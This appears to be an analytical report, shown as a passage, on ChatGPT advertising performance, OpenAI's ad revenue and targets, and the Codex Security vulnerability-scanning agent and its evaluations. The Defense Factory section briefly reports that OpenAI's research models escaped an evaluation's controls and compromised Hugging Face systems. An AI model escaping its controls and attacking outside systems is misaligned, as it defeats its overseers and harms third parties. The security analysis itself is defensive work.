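OpenAI published these examples on 31 August, several days after agencies complained on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) found that many agencies were similarly disappointed. Peter Jaffray of Choice OMG, an Edmonton agency, ran a small campaign in Ontario and Alberta and found no interested buyers, though he considered the ads cheap.

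The New York agency GrowthLine Marketing told Localogy that a client's ads had more than 46,000 views and 314 clicks at $8.12 each. They produced a single lead (a potential customer who gets in touch), at a cost of $2,550. The client paid by the click, but its spending works out to about $55 per thousand views, close to the launch price.

One lead is too few to judge by. If 1% of clickers normally became leads, a campaign of this size would still bring in one lead or none about 18% of the time. GrowthLine also noticed that visitors left the client's website quickly, which is better evidence because it draws on all the visits. The agency suspects the audience is part of the problem, because people who pay for ChatGPT's more expensive plans see no ads, and they tend to be the affluent people advertisers most want.

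Another agency had a click rate of 0.6%, compared with its usual 2%, and paid about $7 per click, according to Stacked Marketer's *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI’s ad revenue doesn’t, and Claude has a twin* (2026). The low click rates, at least, look typical of the United States. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S* that click rates passed 1% in four countries but not in the US, based on a panel of internet users tracked by the research company Similarweb.

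Stacked Marketer adds that OpenAI's click counts did not match those in Google Analytics, the tool many websites use to count visitors. Part of the difference may come from OpenAI's review software, which visits the pages that ads link to. Analytics tools may count those visits as paid traffic, though OpenAI does not charge for them.

### How the ads compare with Google's

The best independent evidence is a working paper from October 2026 by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. They used sales records from online shops, so the results do not depend on OpenAI's reporting or on which advertisers chose to discuss their results. The Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026) reports that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in $0.89 on average,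 compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. It also reports that 0.37% of the ChatGPT visits ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of the Google visits.

Dividing revenue per visit by the purchase rate gives an average order of roughly $240 from ChatGPT ads and $210 from Google's. Buyers therefore seem to spend about the same in both cases, and ChatGPT's problem is that so few visitors from its ads buy anything.

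Kaiser and Schulze also estimated the return on each dollar of advertising at $0.52 for ChatGPT and $3.40 for Google. This comparison is weaker than the one for revenue per visit. *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026) points out that the revenue per visit comes from early data, while the return per dollar is an estimate. The researchers did not know what each shop had paid, so they used a price of $1.72 per click from the largest publicly known account (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*).

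The answer depends heavily on that price, as the table shows for an average visit worth $0.89.

| Price per click | What the price represents | Sales per ad dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | Would match Google's return | $3.40 |
| $0.30 | Would give OpenAI's threefold return | $3.00 |
| $0.89 | Sales would equal the cost of the ads | $1.00 |
| $1.72 | Largest publicly known account | $0.52 |
| $3.00 | Bottom of the range Osmundson reports | $0.30 |

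The $1.72 figure may make ChatGPT look cheaper than it is, since most of the other published prices are higher. But some of those prices probably come from businesses such as software companies, for which a customer is worth far more than a retail order, so the average for online shops does not apply to them.

In the paper, 82% of the 102 advertisers with complete revenue data recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. Small campaigns could explain much of this. At a purchase rate of 0.37%, an advertiser with 50 visits would have an 83% chance of selling nothing. At Google's rate of 1.17%, the chance would still be 56%. The averages are therefore a better guide to results than the 82% figure.

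The study may also understate what the ads can do. Its data end on 22 August, only weeks after OpenAI made conversion bidding widely available, so later campaigns may do better. If OpenAI's review software added visits to the shops' Google Analytics records, the ads' purchase rate would look too low. Google's figures may also overstate what its ads achieve, because some people who click a search ad had searched for the shop by name and would have bought there anyway. I still expect a gap after correcting for all this, because revenue per visit differs nearly threefold.

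ChatGPT ads also reach people at a different time than search ads do. According to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search*, Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that triggered a ChatGPT ad would not have triggered a Google Shopping ad. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to train for a first race may need shoes in a month, while someone who searches Google for a particular model is nearly ready to buy. OpenAI makes a similar argument for counting people who see an ad and buy later. If OpenAI is right, counting only sales from the same visit understates the value of the ads. But nobody has published an experiment showing that these later sales exist, and the people asking about training may not want shoes.

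Shops may also be losing some of the free visitors they used to get from ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries that had ChatGPT ads with the 27 EU countries, which did not, and adjusted for changes in each shop's popularity using visits from unpaid Google results. After ads arrived, ChatGPT's unpaid links sent shops about 6% to 8% fewer visitors, who were as likely to buy as before. Some people may have clicked an ad instead of a link in the answer, in which case advertisers were paying for some visits they would have had for free. Others may have trusted the recommendations less. Both explanations fit the visit counts.

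The nearest comparison with social media predates ChatGPT's ads. Kaiser and Schulze followed unpaid visits from ChatGPT to 973 shops between August 2024 and July 2025, in a study that Nordqvist (2026) summarizes in *ChatGPT referrals converted better than paid social in an online retail study*. By the end of that period, these visitors were more likely to order than those from paid social media, but less likely than those from most other sources. Schulze says the unpaid recommendations perform substantially better than ChatGPT's ads, so the result doesn't apply to the ads.

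### Custom audiences and the promise about narrow targeting

When the test began in February, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". By 14 May, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukenas had posted screenshots of a tool that let advertisers upload customer lists, so they could target particular people as well as subjects. PPC Land compares it to a tool that Meta, Facebook's owner, built years ago.

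OpenAI's main guardrail on the lists advertisers upload is a minimum size. An advertiser can target a list, or change its bids for the people on it, only if the list matches at least 25,000 ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. Ads Manager does not show who matched, and OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in the European Economic Area and Switzerland while personalized ads are unavailable there. Its terms also ban lists bought from data brokers, according to another article by Digital Applied (2026).

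The minimum applied to every list at first, but OpenAI later dropped it for lists of people who should not see an ad, as PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* reports. This exception is sensible because excluding 3,000 existing customers does not single anyone out. The running shop can now avoid paying to reach people who already buy from it, though it still has too few customers to target them with ads.

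The minimum stops an advertiser from uploading ten names and targeting only those people in ChatGPT. It is less clear whether it prevents such narrow targeting when an advertiser combines a large list with other filters. For example, a retailer could upload 25,000 customers from across the country and then limit the campaign to one postal code, where only a few dozen of them live. OpenAI requires that 25,000 people remain after an advertiser removes an excluded list, but its help page gives no similar rule for location. OpenAI could close this gap by applying the minimum to the audience that remains after every filter.

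Purchase tracking raises a different privacy question, because the information flows to OpenAI. In its privacy policy of 30 April, OpenAI says it receives purchase data from advertisers to measure how well ads work, according to The Keyword. OpenAI can now learn that someone who asked ChatGPT about running later bought shoes, and from which shop. Its response is its existing promise that advertisers see only totals, never chats, which doesn't limit what OpenAI itself learns. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to collect more of this data, since conversion bidding works better with more purchases to learn from.

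## How much advertising contributes to OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI has announced four annualized figures for its advertising revenue in 2026. In late March, a spokesperson said the American pilot had passed $100 million within six weeks of its launch, according to Reuters. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that the business had reached $1 billion. At an Axios summit in early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said advertising had been running at $2 billion before the holidays and was at $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

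### What Cyber Monday adds

The four figures are not all annualized from the same period. The $1 billion is one month's ad revenue multiplied by 12, or about $83 million a month, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026). The $3 billion appears to be annualized from Cyber Monday alone. According to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), an Argentine account of Friar's remarks, she said that the figure is based on a single day's sales, that Cyber Monday is an exceptional date for retailers, and that it is too early to know whether the pace will last. EconoTimes is less specific and places the $3 billion after the Cyber Monday "spike", which could cover several days. OpenAI does not appear to have said which periods the $100 million and the $2 billion are based on.

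If iProUP is right, ChatGPT's ads brought in about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday ($3 billion / 365), compared with $5.5 million on an ordinary day at the $2 billion pace. Multiplying that $2.7 million difference by 365 adds $1 billion to the annualized figure. The difference almost disappears under the method OpenAI used in August, which multiplies a month's revenue by 12. With $5.5 million on each of the other 29 days, November's revenue would be about $167 million, or $2.0 billion annualized. The real figure was probably somewhat higher, because Black Friday also falls in November, but $2 billion is still the better guide to what advertising was earning as the month ended.

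AdClarity, a service that tracks online advertising, gives a much lower estimate of $70.7 million for spending on ChatGPT ads in October, iProUP reports. That is less than OpenAI was earning per month in August, and about half of what a steady climb from $1 billion to $2 billion would imply for October. AdClarity probably misses part of the market, because otherwise ad revenue would have fallen in the same weeks that OpenAI opened dozens of new countries to advertisers.

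### The share of OpenAI's total

OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, so advertising made up 4% of it at the $2 billion pace and 6% at the $3 billion pace. The share was about 2.5% in August, assuming total annualized revenue was still near the $40 billion that Sacra's profile of OpenAI (2026) gives for July.

The 4% figure is fairer than the 6%, which is calculated by dividing annualized ad revenue from one very good day by a total that OpenAI probably calculates over a longer period. Muppidi (2026) reported in *Sources* early in the year that OpenAI annualized its total by multiplying the last four weeks' revenue by 12. If it still did so in November, the extra $2.7 million from Cyber Monday would have added only about $33 million to the $50 billion.

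It is also possible that the $50 billion excludes advertising. Sacra writes that OpenAI's annualized figures focus on subscriptions and the API, and exclude licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals. The Journal describes the method as combining subscriptions with projected usage, which does not clearly include ads either. If ads are excluded, their share of revenue would barely change, since $2 billion is 3.8% of $52 billion, but estimates of how the rest of the company was performing would be affected.

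At $2 billion, advertising equals 16% of the gap of about $12.5 billion between OpenAI's run rate and its internal outlook, and at $3 billion it equals 24%. But if the $50 billion already includes ad revenue, that revenue does not fill any of the gap. To close the gap alone, advertising would have needed a run rate of about $14.5 billion at the end of November, about seven times its actual rate.

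If ad revenue grew while total revenue stayed flat, the rest of OpenAI's revenue was flat or slightly down. Assuming ad revenue rose steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion in mid-November, it was about $1.4 billion at the end of September. It then grew by $0.6 billion by the end of November, or $1.6 billion if the Cyber Monday rate counts. If total revenue was exactly $50 billion on both dates, revenue from everything else would have fallen from $48.6 billion to between $47 billion and $48 billion.

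However, both totals are round numbers. If the Journal's sources rounded to the nearest billion, the true total could have risen or fallen by as much as $1 billion. Non-advertising revenue could then have risen by as much as $0.4 billion or fallen by as much as $2.6 billion, and sources who say "roughly" may round even more loosely. If the $50 billion excludes ads, revenue from the rest of the business was flat. The growth of advertising is therefore weak evidence that subscriptions or API sales shrank.

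### An estimate for the whole of 2026

OpenAI has not published its advertising revenue for the year, but drawing straight lines between the announced rates gives a rough estimate. The line starts at zero on 9 February, when the test began, and reaches the $100 million rate at about 26 March. Friar gave no date for the $2 billion rate, but according to iProUP, the climb from $2 billion to $3 billion took less than a month, so 15 November is a reasonable guess. The last two rows of the table are alternatives for the same weeks.

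| Period in 2026 | Days | Average annualized rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | 45 | $0.05 billion | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | 158 | $0.55 billion | $238 million |
| 31 August to 15 November | 76 | $1.5 billion | $312 million |
| 15 November to 31 December, staying at $2 billion | 46 | $2.0 billion | $252 million |
| 15 November to 31 December, rising to $3 billion and staying there | 46 | $2.84 billion | $358 million |

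Advertising revenue totals about $808 million if Cyber Monday was a one-day peak and about $914 million if the $3 billion pace holds through December. Assuming the $2 billion pace began at the start of November adds only $20 million to $40 million.

Assuming straight-line growth between the announced figures probably overstates ad revenue, because young businesses tend to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Assuming a constant percentage growth rate instead lowers the estimate by about $80 million, mostly between March and August. December's revenue could be higher or lower than assumed, and each $1 billion difference in annualized revenue would change the month's total by about $85 million. OpenAI may also have passed some revenue milestones days or weeks before announcing them, which would raise the estimate slightly.

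Digiday estimates about $330 million for the first eight months, compared with $244 million in the table. Digiday seems to have assumed a steady climb to $83 million a month over eight full months, which gives $333 million. But OpenAI showed no ads in January, and the March figure shows that growth was slow at first.

### The $2.5 billion target

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, citing a source familiar with recent presentations. Even the higher estimate is a little over a third of that.

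OpenAI's $2.5 billion advertising target was for full-year revenue, and the company will almost certainly miss it. Axios lists the figure as the first in a series of yearly revenues, and The Information, which reported on OpenAI's own forecasts, gives $2.4 billion for revenue generated this year. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* also describes the target as money OpenAI expected to make during the year. Some later accounts make the target sound like a run rate. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026), for instance, describes a target of $2.5 billion "by the end of the year". OpenAI would have beaten a run-rate target of that size on Cyber Monday.

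By August it was already fairly clear that OpenAI would miss its advertising goals. Nate Elliot, an analyst at eMarketer, praised the speed of its growth but said it would miss them "by a country mile". Digiday calculated that OpenAI would need more than $541 million a month from September to December to meet them, and that growing to that level from $83 million a month would mean ending the year at an annual run rate of about $12 billion.

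Missing this target may explain part of the larger shortfall. If ad revenue had climbed steadily from March and totaled $2.5 billion for the year, its annualized rate would have been about $5.7 billion at the end of November, $2.7 billion to $3.7 billion above the rates Friar gave. If OpenAI's internal outlook still included the April plan for ads, advertising would account for between a fifth and a third of the $12.5 billion gap. Nobody has reported whether the outlook included that plan, and the Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2 for the shortfall.

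EconoTimes reports a projection of about $35 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2026. Advertising would contribute between 2.3% and 2.6% of that, compared with 7% if it had met its target. OpenAI would reach the projected total without any further growth this year: Sacra gives first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion, and adding $6.7 billion for the second quarter, $10 billion for the third and $12.5 billion for a fourth quarter at the current pace gives $34.9 billion.

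### The comparison with early Google and Facebook

OpenAI's ad business has started much faster than Google's or Facebook's did. In September, Battelle (2026) estimated in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that OpenAI would collect half a billion dollars from ads in its first full year. Adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the year after it launched AdWords, its system for selling search ads, and Facebook earned $80 million in the year after it put ads in its News Feed. At $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion in 2026, OpenAI's ad revenue would be about five times Google's and at least ten times Facebook's.

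The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because OpenAI started with far greater advantages. ChatGPT already had nearly 900 million weekly users, and companies were used to buying ads online. Digital advertising received less than 5% of corporate marketing budgets in 2001, as Battelle notes, and now makes up more than 70% of advertising spending.

The mature online ad market that helped OpenAI at the start could limit its growth later. Google and Facebook grew for years as advertisers moved money online from newspapers and television, but that move is mostly over. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together take 63% of digital ad spending, so OpenAI will have to win much of its growth from companies with more data and experience. Battelle calculates that if OpenAI started from $0.5 billion and matched Google's growth over its first five years, it would reach about $33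 billion, $67 billion short of OpenAI's $100 billion target. Starting from $0.8 billion or $0.9 billion, the same growth would lead to between $50 billion and $60 billion.

Netflix is a more recent example of how slowly an ad business can develop. It introduced a subscription with ads in late 2022, and eMarketer forecasts that its American ad revenue for 2026 will be only $3.26 billion, according to The Information. ChatGPT's ads came close to that annual pace in less than ten months, though only for a day and with sales from many countries. Their early growth is unusually fast, but it is less clear how long it can continue.

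### What $100 billion in 2030 would take

The Information reported internal OpenAI forecasts that differ slightly from the targets Axios reported for the years after 2026. The forecasts put advertising revenue at $102 billion in 2030, out of $284 billion in total revenue, which would raise advertising's share to 36%.

| Year | Advertising target | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | |
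| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times |
| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times |

OpenAI's advertising revenue for 2026 is estimated at only $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion, and the company would need 12 to 14 times as much in 2027 to get back on schedule. If the annual run rate started January at $2 billion and rose steadily, it would have to reach $20 billion by the end of December. Reaching $100 billion in 2030 would mean more than tripling advertising revenue four years in a row.

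Google earned $294.69 billion from advertising in 2025 and Meta earned $196.18 billion, according to Reuters figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*. OpenAI's 2030 target of $100 billion is about a third of Google's figure and half of Meta's. OpenAI's Cyber Monday revenue was $8.2 million, which Meta earned from advertising every 22 minutes on average in 2025.

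OpenAI raised its expectations before it had much evidence that the ads would sell. Around the time of the January announcement, The Information reported that the company projected $110 billion through 2030 from non-paying users, probably including shopping commissions. In February the investor Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, suggested that OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". By April the company's five yearly targets for advertising alone added up to $191.5 billion, although the pilot had only just passed $100 million in annualized revenue.

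The targets assume that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Reaching that from today's 1.2 billion would take growth of about 23% a year. User growth is the easier part of the plan, since ChatGPT added 200 million users in the two months to early November, according to Sacra. At the $2 billion annual pace, advertising brings in about $1.67 a year for each weekly user. At that rate, 2.75 billion users would bring in only $4.6 billion a year. To earn $100 billion, OpenAI would need about $36 per user, nearly 22 times as much.

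OpenAI's own forecast of ad revenue per user is even higher. It expected $3.50 this year, $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, about what Meta earns now, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026). Dividing the $102 billion forecast for 2030 by $60 gives 1.7 billion people, so the forecast probably counts only users who see ads. Meta, which gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, has spent many years raising its revenue per user, while OpenAI plans to reach the same level in its fifth year of selling ads.

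OpenAI could earn more per user by showing more ads or charging more for each one. It already has more ad space than its own advertisers fill. In November it signed agreements with Magnite and PubMatic, two companies that sell ad space for publishers, to help fill the rest, Sacra reports. For now, growth therefore depends more on advertisers' demand than on the number of users. More than 100,000 advertisers have used the service, according to iProUP, an average of at most $20,000 a year each at the $2 billion pace. Many will spend more only if their ads bring in more sales, and the online shops that Kaiser and Schulze studied earned about a third as much from a ChatGPT ad visit as from a Google one.

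OpenAI now reportedly wants employees to put short-term revenue ahead of expanding its user base, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). That priority fits the 2030 target. Slower user growth would make it harder to reach 2.75 billion users, but it would hurt the target less than a failure to raise revenue per user. The risk is that more ads make people use ChatGPT less.

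Outside forecasts are far below OpenAI's target of $100 billion. eMarketer expects companies to spend $5.41 billion on ads in all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. OpenAI's target is worldwide, but even if only a quarter of the revenue came from ads shown in the United States, that would be $25 billion. The eMarketer forecast now looks too low, because ChatGPT alone was already earning at least $2 billion a year from ads worldwide by November 2026. But even if US spending turns out to be several times the forecast, OpenAI could still fall well short of $100 billion.

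### What free users cost

OpenAI presents advertising as a way to pay for free access, so another test is whether ad revenue covers the cost of serving free users. According to Sacra, more than 50 million consumers had subscriptions in February, or about one in 18 weekly users.

OpenAI does not publish what it costs to serve free users, and company-wide figures vary. Leaked accounts put the direct cost of running its services at $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $2.65 billion in 2024, according to AI Directory. Sacra puts the cost of inference, the computing that produces a model's answers, at $8.4 billion in 2025 and projects $14.1 billion for 2026. Ads would cover 14% of the 2026 projection at the $2 billion pace and 21% at $3 billion. Advertising therefore pays for free users' computing only if they account for less than about a fifth of the total. That seems unlikely because they make up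 most of ChatGPT's users, though paying customers ask for much more demanding work, such as writing software.

Whether ads cover the cost of serving a free user depends heavily on which model the user gets. Suppose someone sends 1,000 messages a year, each with 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input and a 500-token answer. At the October API prices listed by Sacra, they would cost $0.45 on GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, and $9 on the larger GPT-6.1 Sol. The $1.67 that ads bring in per user would easily cover the cost of Luna but less than a fifth of the cost of Sol. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges developers, but web searches, images and long conversations would add to them.

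Falling prices improve the case for ads. GPT-4 cost developers $30 per million input tokens in 2023, while GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2. If the cost of an answer keeps falling while ad revenue per user rises, free users could become profitable long before OpenAI nears $100 billion. Until then, ads reduce its losses, because OpenAI would have answered most of these questions anyway and showing an ad adds little to the cost of an answer.

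## Codex Security, the tool that finds and fixes flaws in code

Cybersecurity was the other business OpenAI named in its reply to the Journal, and Codex Security is one of the main products in that business. This software agent searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), checks whether they are real, and proposes patches to fix them.

Many companies know of more flaws in their software than their staff have time to check and repair. If a scanner reports 300 possible flaws, someone has to work out which are real and how serious they are, find the team responsible, and write and test each repair. Volunteers who maintain open-source software often have even less time. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added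 in a year.

### From Aardvark to Codex Security

OpenAI unveiled the tool's first version, Aardvark, on 30 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025). Only selected partners could use it. On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed it Codex Security, built it into its programming agent Codex, and gave ChatGPT's business, education and Pro customers a preview with a month of free use. The launch put OpenAI in competition with established security vendors and rival AI labs, as Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) noted.

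On 22 June, OpenAI updated the Codex Security plugin to focus more on fixing flaws. Developers can use it to scan a whole codebase or a single change. They can also give it a backlog of flaws reported by other scanners or outside researchers, and it will check them and write patches for the whole backlog.

In July OpenAI published the code of a command-line version of Codex Security, but only approved customers could use the scanner behind it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). By the end of September a cloud version was reviewing code changes as developers submitted them to the code-hosting site GitHub (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). On 12 November OpenAI introduced Daybreak Defense Factory, which runs both the scans and the patching on remote machines. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit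 Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) describes it as a way to prepare fixes faster.

### How it handles a flaw

Suppose an online shop has a page that shows customers their invoices. The page checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so one customer could see another customer's invoice.

Codex Security starts by reading all of the shop's code and writing a threat model, which describes what the software does, whom it trusts and where it is exposed. The threat model should include the rule that customers can see only their own invoices. The shop's developers can correct the threat model, which matters because code doesn't always show what its owner intended. For example, a shop that sells to companies might want all of a client's employees to see the same invoices.

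The agent then searches for places where the code breaks such rules. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it checks a project's history when a customer first connects the project, and then checks each new commit (a recorded change to the code). Aardvark did not rely on older automated methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails. Fuzzing would probably miss the invoice flaw, because the page works without error and the flaw is apparent only to a reader who knows that invoices are private.

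Next, Codex Security tries to confirm the flaw in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the real shop. It could create two fictional customers and check whether one can see the other's invoice. This works best when the shop has supplied a setup where its software can run. Without one, the agent relies more on reading the code, and more false alarms are likely to get through.

Finally, the agent proposes a patch, in this case a line that compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer. A developer decides whether to accept it. The developer can also change the agent's rating of the flaw if it seems too high or too low, and the agent can use the correction in later scans.

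### What OpenAI's own figures show

OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories (stored project code). Some of the flaws were already known, and OpenAI had planted others. It did not publish the number of repositories or flaws. It also did not publish the number of false alarms, so the 92% figure doesn't show how often Aardvark was right when it flagged a flaw.

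The March figures come from real use. Over 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits by outside testers and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one serious finding per 106 commits, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the tool spares reviewers from noise. But a tool that missed most flaws would also have a low rate, and OpenAI did not say how many of the findings were correct.

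OpenAI also said that during the test period, false alarms fell by more than 50% and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. Without the starting rates, it is impossible to work out the current ones. A 50% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 5%, or from 80% to 40%, in which case developers would still waste a lot of time on false alarms.

By 22 June the totals had grown to more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, a little over two per codebase, and OpenAI's system had automatically classed more than 500,000 as fixed. The larger number is harder to interpret because a flaw can disappear when a developer deletes or rewrites the code for another reason, and OpenAI did not say how many of the fixes were Codex Security patches. At March's rate, 30 million commits would produce about 280,000 critical or high-severity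 findings, so many of the 500,000 were probably less serious.

Customers have published little to settle these questions. NETGEAR, which makes networking equipment, said in OpenAI's March announcement that the results "exceeded expectations", but gave no numbers. OpenAI also said that vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, was using the tool to find and patch flaws as part of its normal work. The public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities offers stronger evidence. By March, OpenAI's findings had led to 14 entries, two of them for flaws that others had also reported. These are real flaws in widely used software, but the entries don't show how many false reports the tool also produced.

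### A test by a competitor

The most detailed outside test comes from Snyk, which sells a rival scanner, Snyk Code. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several tools on 20 open-source web applications containing 108 vulnerabilities. They ran Codex Security with three OpenAI models. No tool received hints. To earn credit, a tool had to name the right type of flaw and locate it within two lines. For most of the flaws, it had to locate both the point where an attacker's input enters and the point where it does harm.

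| Tool | Flaws matched, of 108 | Findings reported | Share of findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% |
| Claude Code's security review, Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 75% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 21% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 16% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 13% |

Codex Security did much worse than the other two, largely because it reported the wrong lines. With Sol, it located 80 of the 108 flaws in the right file, but it tended to report a line about six lines above the dangerous one, often the first line of the function. Allowing an error of ten lines instead of two added 37 matches for Codex Security and none for Snyk Code.

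Tal and colleagues argue that developers need the exact line to act on a finding. This is true of a long function, but a developer would probably find the flaw in a short one by reading it from the top. The 80, or 74%, is therefore a better measure of what Codex Security detects. That is well below the 92% OpenAI reported for Aardvark on a different test.

The last column overstates the false alarms, because a real flaw reported six lines too high counts as a miss. Crediting Sol with all 80 would raise its share to about 30%, still far below Claude Code's. The answer key was also incomplete. The researchers checked findings that several tools agreed on and confirmed seven real flaws that were in neither the key nor Snyk Code's reports. Codex Security had reported all seven, and Claude Code six.

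Snyk has a stake in the result, and its employees chose the applications and planted some of the flaws, but they published their data and reported the seven flaws their product had missed. They ran each tool only once per application. They used Codex Security in a mode that reports flaws without repairing them, so the test does not cover its patches. The test suggests that customers should compare models before paying for the largest, because Sol cost 35 times as much to run as Luna and matched 11 fewer flaws.

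### Patch the Planet

The best public evidence on patches comes from Patch the Planet, which OpenAI started in June with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, using OpenAI's models and Codex Security to look for flaws. The engineer checks the results and writes patches, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject.

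In the first week, engineers worked on 19 projects, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL, and maintainers merged 37 patches, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). One repair fixed an authorization flaw at python.org, the same general kind of flaw as the shop's missing check. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472.

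Maintainers had accepted 70% of the 679 patches, which is a good result for changes to critical software. The other 207 were still open, so either maintainers had rejected none or the count leaves out rejections.

However, these results depend heavily on the engineers. They reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it because, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges, the models "also produce a high volume of false positives". The engineers also removed duplicates and corrected severity ratings. A company that buys Codex Security has to do this work itself or pay someone else to do it.

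The maintainers' comments on Trail of Bits' site are very positive, though the company presumably chose which to publish. One maintainer says the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in code that had been through a security audit the year before and countless AI scans since. Several maintainers praise the engineers as much as the findings.

The programme also supports Codex Security's practice of writing a threat model before it searches for flaws. Trail of Bits found that models without guidance rate every flaw as critical, and that a project's own security documentation and threat model were the best remedy. This suggests that customers should take the time to correct the threat model Codex Security writes.

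### OpenAI's Defense Factory

In early September OpenAI described how it had used its tools on its own systems, an approach it calls a Defense Factory. It later gave the November product the same name. According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, the work began with an emergency sprint in which more than 250 people covered over 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

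OpenAI had reason to hurry because in July its research models had escaped the controls on an evaluation and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other companies, uses the incident to show how agents can combine several weaknesses.

Agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software, and OpenAI puts the false-alarm rate after this testing at 0.81%. Of 1,000 tested findings, agents would reproduce about 195, and fewer than two of those would be false alarms if that rate applies to them. The rate does not cover the other 805. Some would be false alarms, but others could be real flaws that the agents failed to reproduce in the test environment, and someone still has to decide what to do with them.

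Codex wrote all the patches, and OpenAI rolled back only 0.53% of them. This suggests that the patches rarely broke anything important. It is weaker evidence that they removed the flaws, because a harmless patch that fixes nothing would also stay in place. OpenAI's follow-up checks found that some merged patches were not running on its machines. *Defense Factory*, the Japanese version of OpenAI's account, cautions that a finding marked as done may not have been independently checked after deployment.

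OpenAI's account shows that the approach can work on a large and complicated system, but OpenAI had unusually good conditions. It had its latest cyber models, staff who knew them well, and permission to put the work ahead of almost everything else. It still had to build isolated copies of its services before agents could test findings reliably. The playbook advises companies to track human effort and cost, but OpenAI did not publish its own costs. One outside example in the playbook is the finance company Ramp, which fixed about 100 issues in six days, though OpenAI does not say that Ramp used Codex Security.

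### Whether repairs can keep up

A common objection to tools like Codex Security is that they overwhelm the people who must fix the flaws. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on Android apps, says that agents now report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them. Open-source maintainers had already told OpenAI by March that they were getting too many low-quality reports.

OpenAI largely accepts this. In June it wrote that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities", and it presented the updated plugin as its answer. Trail of Bits agrees that finding bugs is now easier than confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers will accept.

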